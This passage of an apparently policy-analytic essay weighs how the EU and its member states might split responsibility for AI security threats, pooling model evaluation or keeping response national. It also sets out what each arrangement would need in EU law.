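It is harder to name a government that argued for a purely national approach to frontier AI in late 2026, but the position is clearer from how governments have behaved. They told the Court of Justice that their national security measures were outside EU law, and in October 2026 the Council wanted cyber incident reports to go to national entry points first. Officials often assume the same division of responsibility. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said a planned emergency protocol for hostile acts short of armed attack would examine "what member states could do" (Daily Sabah's *EU security protocol must complement NATO, not duplicate it*). The protocol is not specific to AI.

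The argument runs as follows:

1. States have the intelligence services, the police and the armed forces.
2. Governments answer to voters for how they use them.
3. Intelligence services share secrets only with people they trust.
4. Therefore responsibility for security threats from AI should stay with the states.

The first premise accurately describes the present arrangement, but critics can say that it does not justify it. Some states also have very little of this capacity. In the Hugging Face incident, the company under attack contained the intrusion itself. But a European service would take years to build and would still need people who know the local courts, networks and languages. States can also pool people without giving up command. In a Lithuanian-led project under the Union's defence cooperation framework, several countries keep joint cyber response teams ready to help one another.

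The second premise has support in German constitutional law. In its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court listed control over police and military force among the matters most important to a state's democratic self-government. If police raid the wrong flat on a tip from an AI company, a national parliament can question the minister, and voters can replace the government.

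Voters can only replace their own government. If Portugal leaves infected hospital software connected and the attack spreads to Spain, Spanish patients cannot vote against the Portuguese health minister. National accountability for secret services can also be weak, as the Pegasus affair showed. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission, but it must dismiss all the commissioners together and needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so dismissal is poorly suited to punishing one bad raid. Accountability is therefore a good reason to keep arrests and military action national, while common rules can limit the harm that one country's neglect does to another. Accountability matters much less for laboratory tests of models, because they don't coerce anyone.

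The best evidence for the third premise is the EU's own intelligence centre, which receives only what national services choose to send. Supporters of a larger EU role could answer that services will learn to trust an EU body only by working with it. Hungary's idea of security-cleared evaluators would be a modest start. But making intelligence sharing compulsory would probably not work, because a service that feared for its informant could send a vague summary and claim to have complied, and nobody in Brussels would know what it had left out.

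Much of the work on models requires less secrecy. A test showing that a model can break into a simulated power grid does not reveal a spy's identity. Some results will still be too dangerous to circulate widely, but a body can protect them without running an intelligence service. The argument for keeping responsibility with member states is therefore strong for intelligence and coercion but weak for testing.

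### The case for pooling assessment and leaving response national

Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues' *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) fits this third position best, although it is not presented as a plan for dividing responsibility. The German economist Monika Schnitzer convened its senior experts, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Margrethe Vestager, a former executive vice-president of the Commission. The strategy names AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems as threats to Europe. Uuk reports that one of its contributors presented it to the AI Board on 18 November.

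Krone's *Experten-Papier* reports that the strategy has more than 40 recommendations that member states and the Commission could adopt. They include bringing frontier AI expertise into the EU institutions and strengthening critical infrastructure against AI threats. Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) adds that governments should include AI threats in their crisis preparedness plans, and that a new alliance of member states should work on the security of AI supply chains. Much of the preparation would still fall to governments and the operators of hospitals and power grids.

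*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* offers little on the armed forces because it leaves out military AI. It is also not a consensus document, so Bengio or Vestager may not agree with every recommendation. No company, government or EU institution funded or commissioned it.

The argument for this division is:

1. Providers sell the same models throughout the Union, so one good evaluation can serve every state.
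2. National authorities can act on an evaluation that someone else carried out.
3. Responding to an attack often needs powers that only states have.
4. Therefore states should pool assessment and keep the response national.

If a single European team evaluates models for the whole Union and wrongly concludes that one cannot attack hospital software, all 27 governments may take too few precautions. The team might also overlook a problem that affects one small country, such as the forgery of its identity cards. The Union could manage both risks by running a common set of tests while the French and German institutes repeat some of them or add their own. The capacity the Commission plans for 2027 could work this way. Pooling evaluations would still not give anyone access to models that developers keep to themselves.

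The second premise is the most doubtful. A report about a model helps a hospital only if it arrives in time and the hospital can use it. In November, the Commission still had no full list of the European systems affected by the summer's agent incidents. Separating the people who understand the models from the people who protect the hospitals could make such gaps in information worse. Hungary's contact points are a sensible answer. A duty officer in each country could receive a warning from the AI Office at night, find out which hospitals use the software and call them. The Finnish and Estonian request for "EU-level arrangements" could mean much the same thing or something more ambitious, such as a joint response force.

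Health policy already works this way. During COVID-19, governments often reached different decisions from similar evidence, which confused travellers and sometimes strained relations between neighbouring countries. Pooled assessment of AI would have the same drawback.

Assessment and response also overlap, since a provider that closes a gang's accounts, or a Commission order that takes a model off the market, is already part of the response. The third premise is therefore too simple, but it is easily corrected if the Commission deals with the provider while states deal with the attackers and the damaged networks. With that correction, the evidence supports this position better than either of the other two, provided that "assessment" means testing models. Pooling intelligence about who is using models against whom will have to remain voluntary while trust between intelligence services is so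 uneven.

### What each change would need in law

| Change | Legal route | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter enforcement, more evaluators, voluntary contact points | Existing law | Mainly the Commission, with Parliament and the Council for extra money |
| A duty for ENISA to test frontier models | Amended agency regulation | Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council |
| Shared evaluators or response teams for some states | Enhanced cooperation or a separate agreement | At least nine states for enhanced cooperation |
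| EU command of national police or compulsory access to all national intelligence | Treaty change | Every member state |

Keeping security national needs no new law, although a government that also wanted to supervise frontier models itself would have to get the AI Act amended. Much of the pooled approach could also start under existing law. CEPS thinks the legal text is mostly sufficient and that the Union needs the means to enforce it. Vestager said the Commission and member states could act on the strategy's recommendations immediately. CFG's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* proposes that the Commission's president order a report on preparedness for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful mental work), which would also need no legislation. The report would be meant to have the same authority as Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the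 European economy.

Voluntary arrangements are weak because people can refuse them. Lawmakers could give ENISA firmer duties through the revision of the Cybersecurity Act they are already discussing. In a July debate summarised by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, Virkkunen urged Parliament to move quickly on the revision. MEPs broadly agreed that Europe depends too much on foreign AI and cloud companies, but disagreed over whether regulation or a lack of investment was the main obstacle.

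Article 4(2) TEU would not prevent such an amendment. If the treaty did not require the AI Act's national security exclusion, as Constantino and van der Linden concluded, the Union probably has more room to legislate than governments have let it use. But their argument concerns rules for companies and public bodies, and no ordinary law could let the Union run an intelligence service or make arrests.

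Enhanced cooperation lets at least nine states act together through the EU's institutions when the Union as a whole cannot reach agreement in a reasonable time. Twenty states used it in 2017 to create the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget. It could support a common group of evaluators if some governments refused to take part, but it cannot give the participants powers that the Union lacks under the treaties. For secret work, governments may prefer an ordinary agreement among themselves, which Article 73 TFEU allows for their security services. Under either arrangement, an attacker could still enter through a country that had not joined.

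Only the most far-reaching version of the first position needs treaty change. Under the ordinary procedure in Article 48 TEU, a convention of national and European politicians normally prepares the text, the governments agree on it unanimously, and every member state ratifies it. A simplified procedure exists, but it cannot increase the Union's competences. The Lisbon Treaty, which Irish voters first rejected in 2008, entered into force almost two years after it was signed. It also introduced the sentence that makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so governments would have to remove a protection they had added for themselves.
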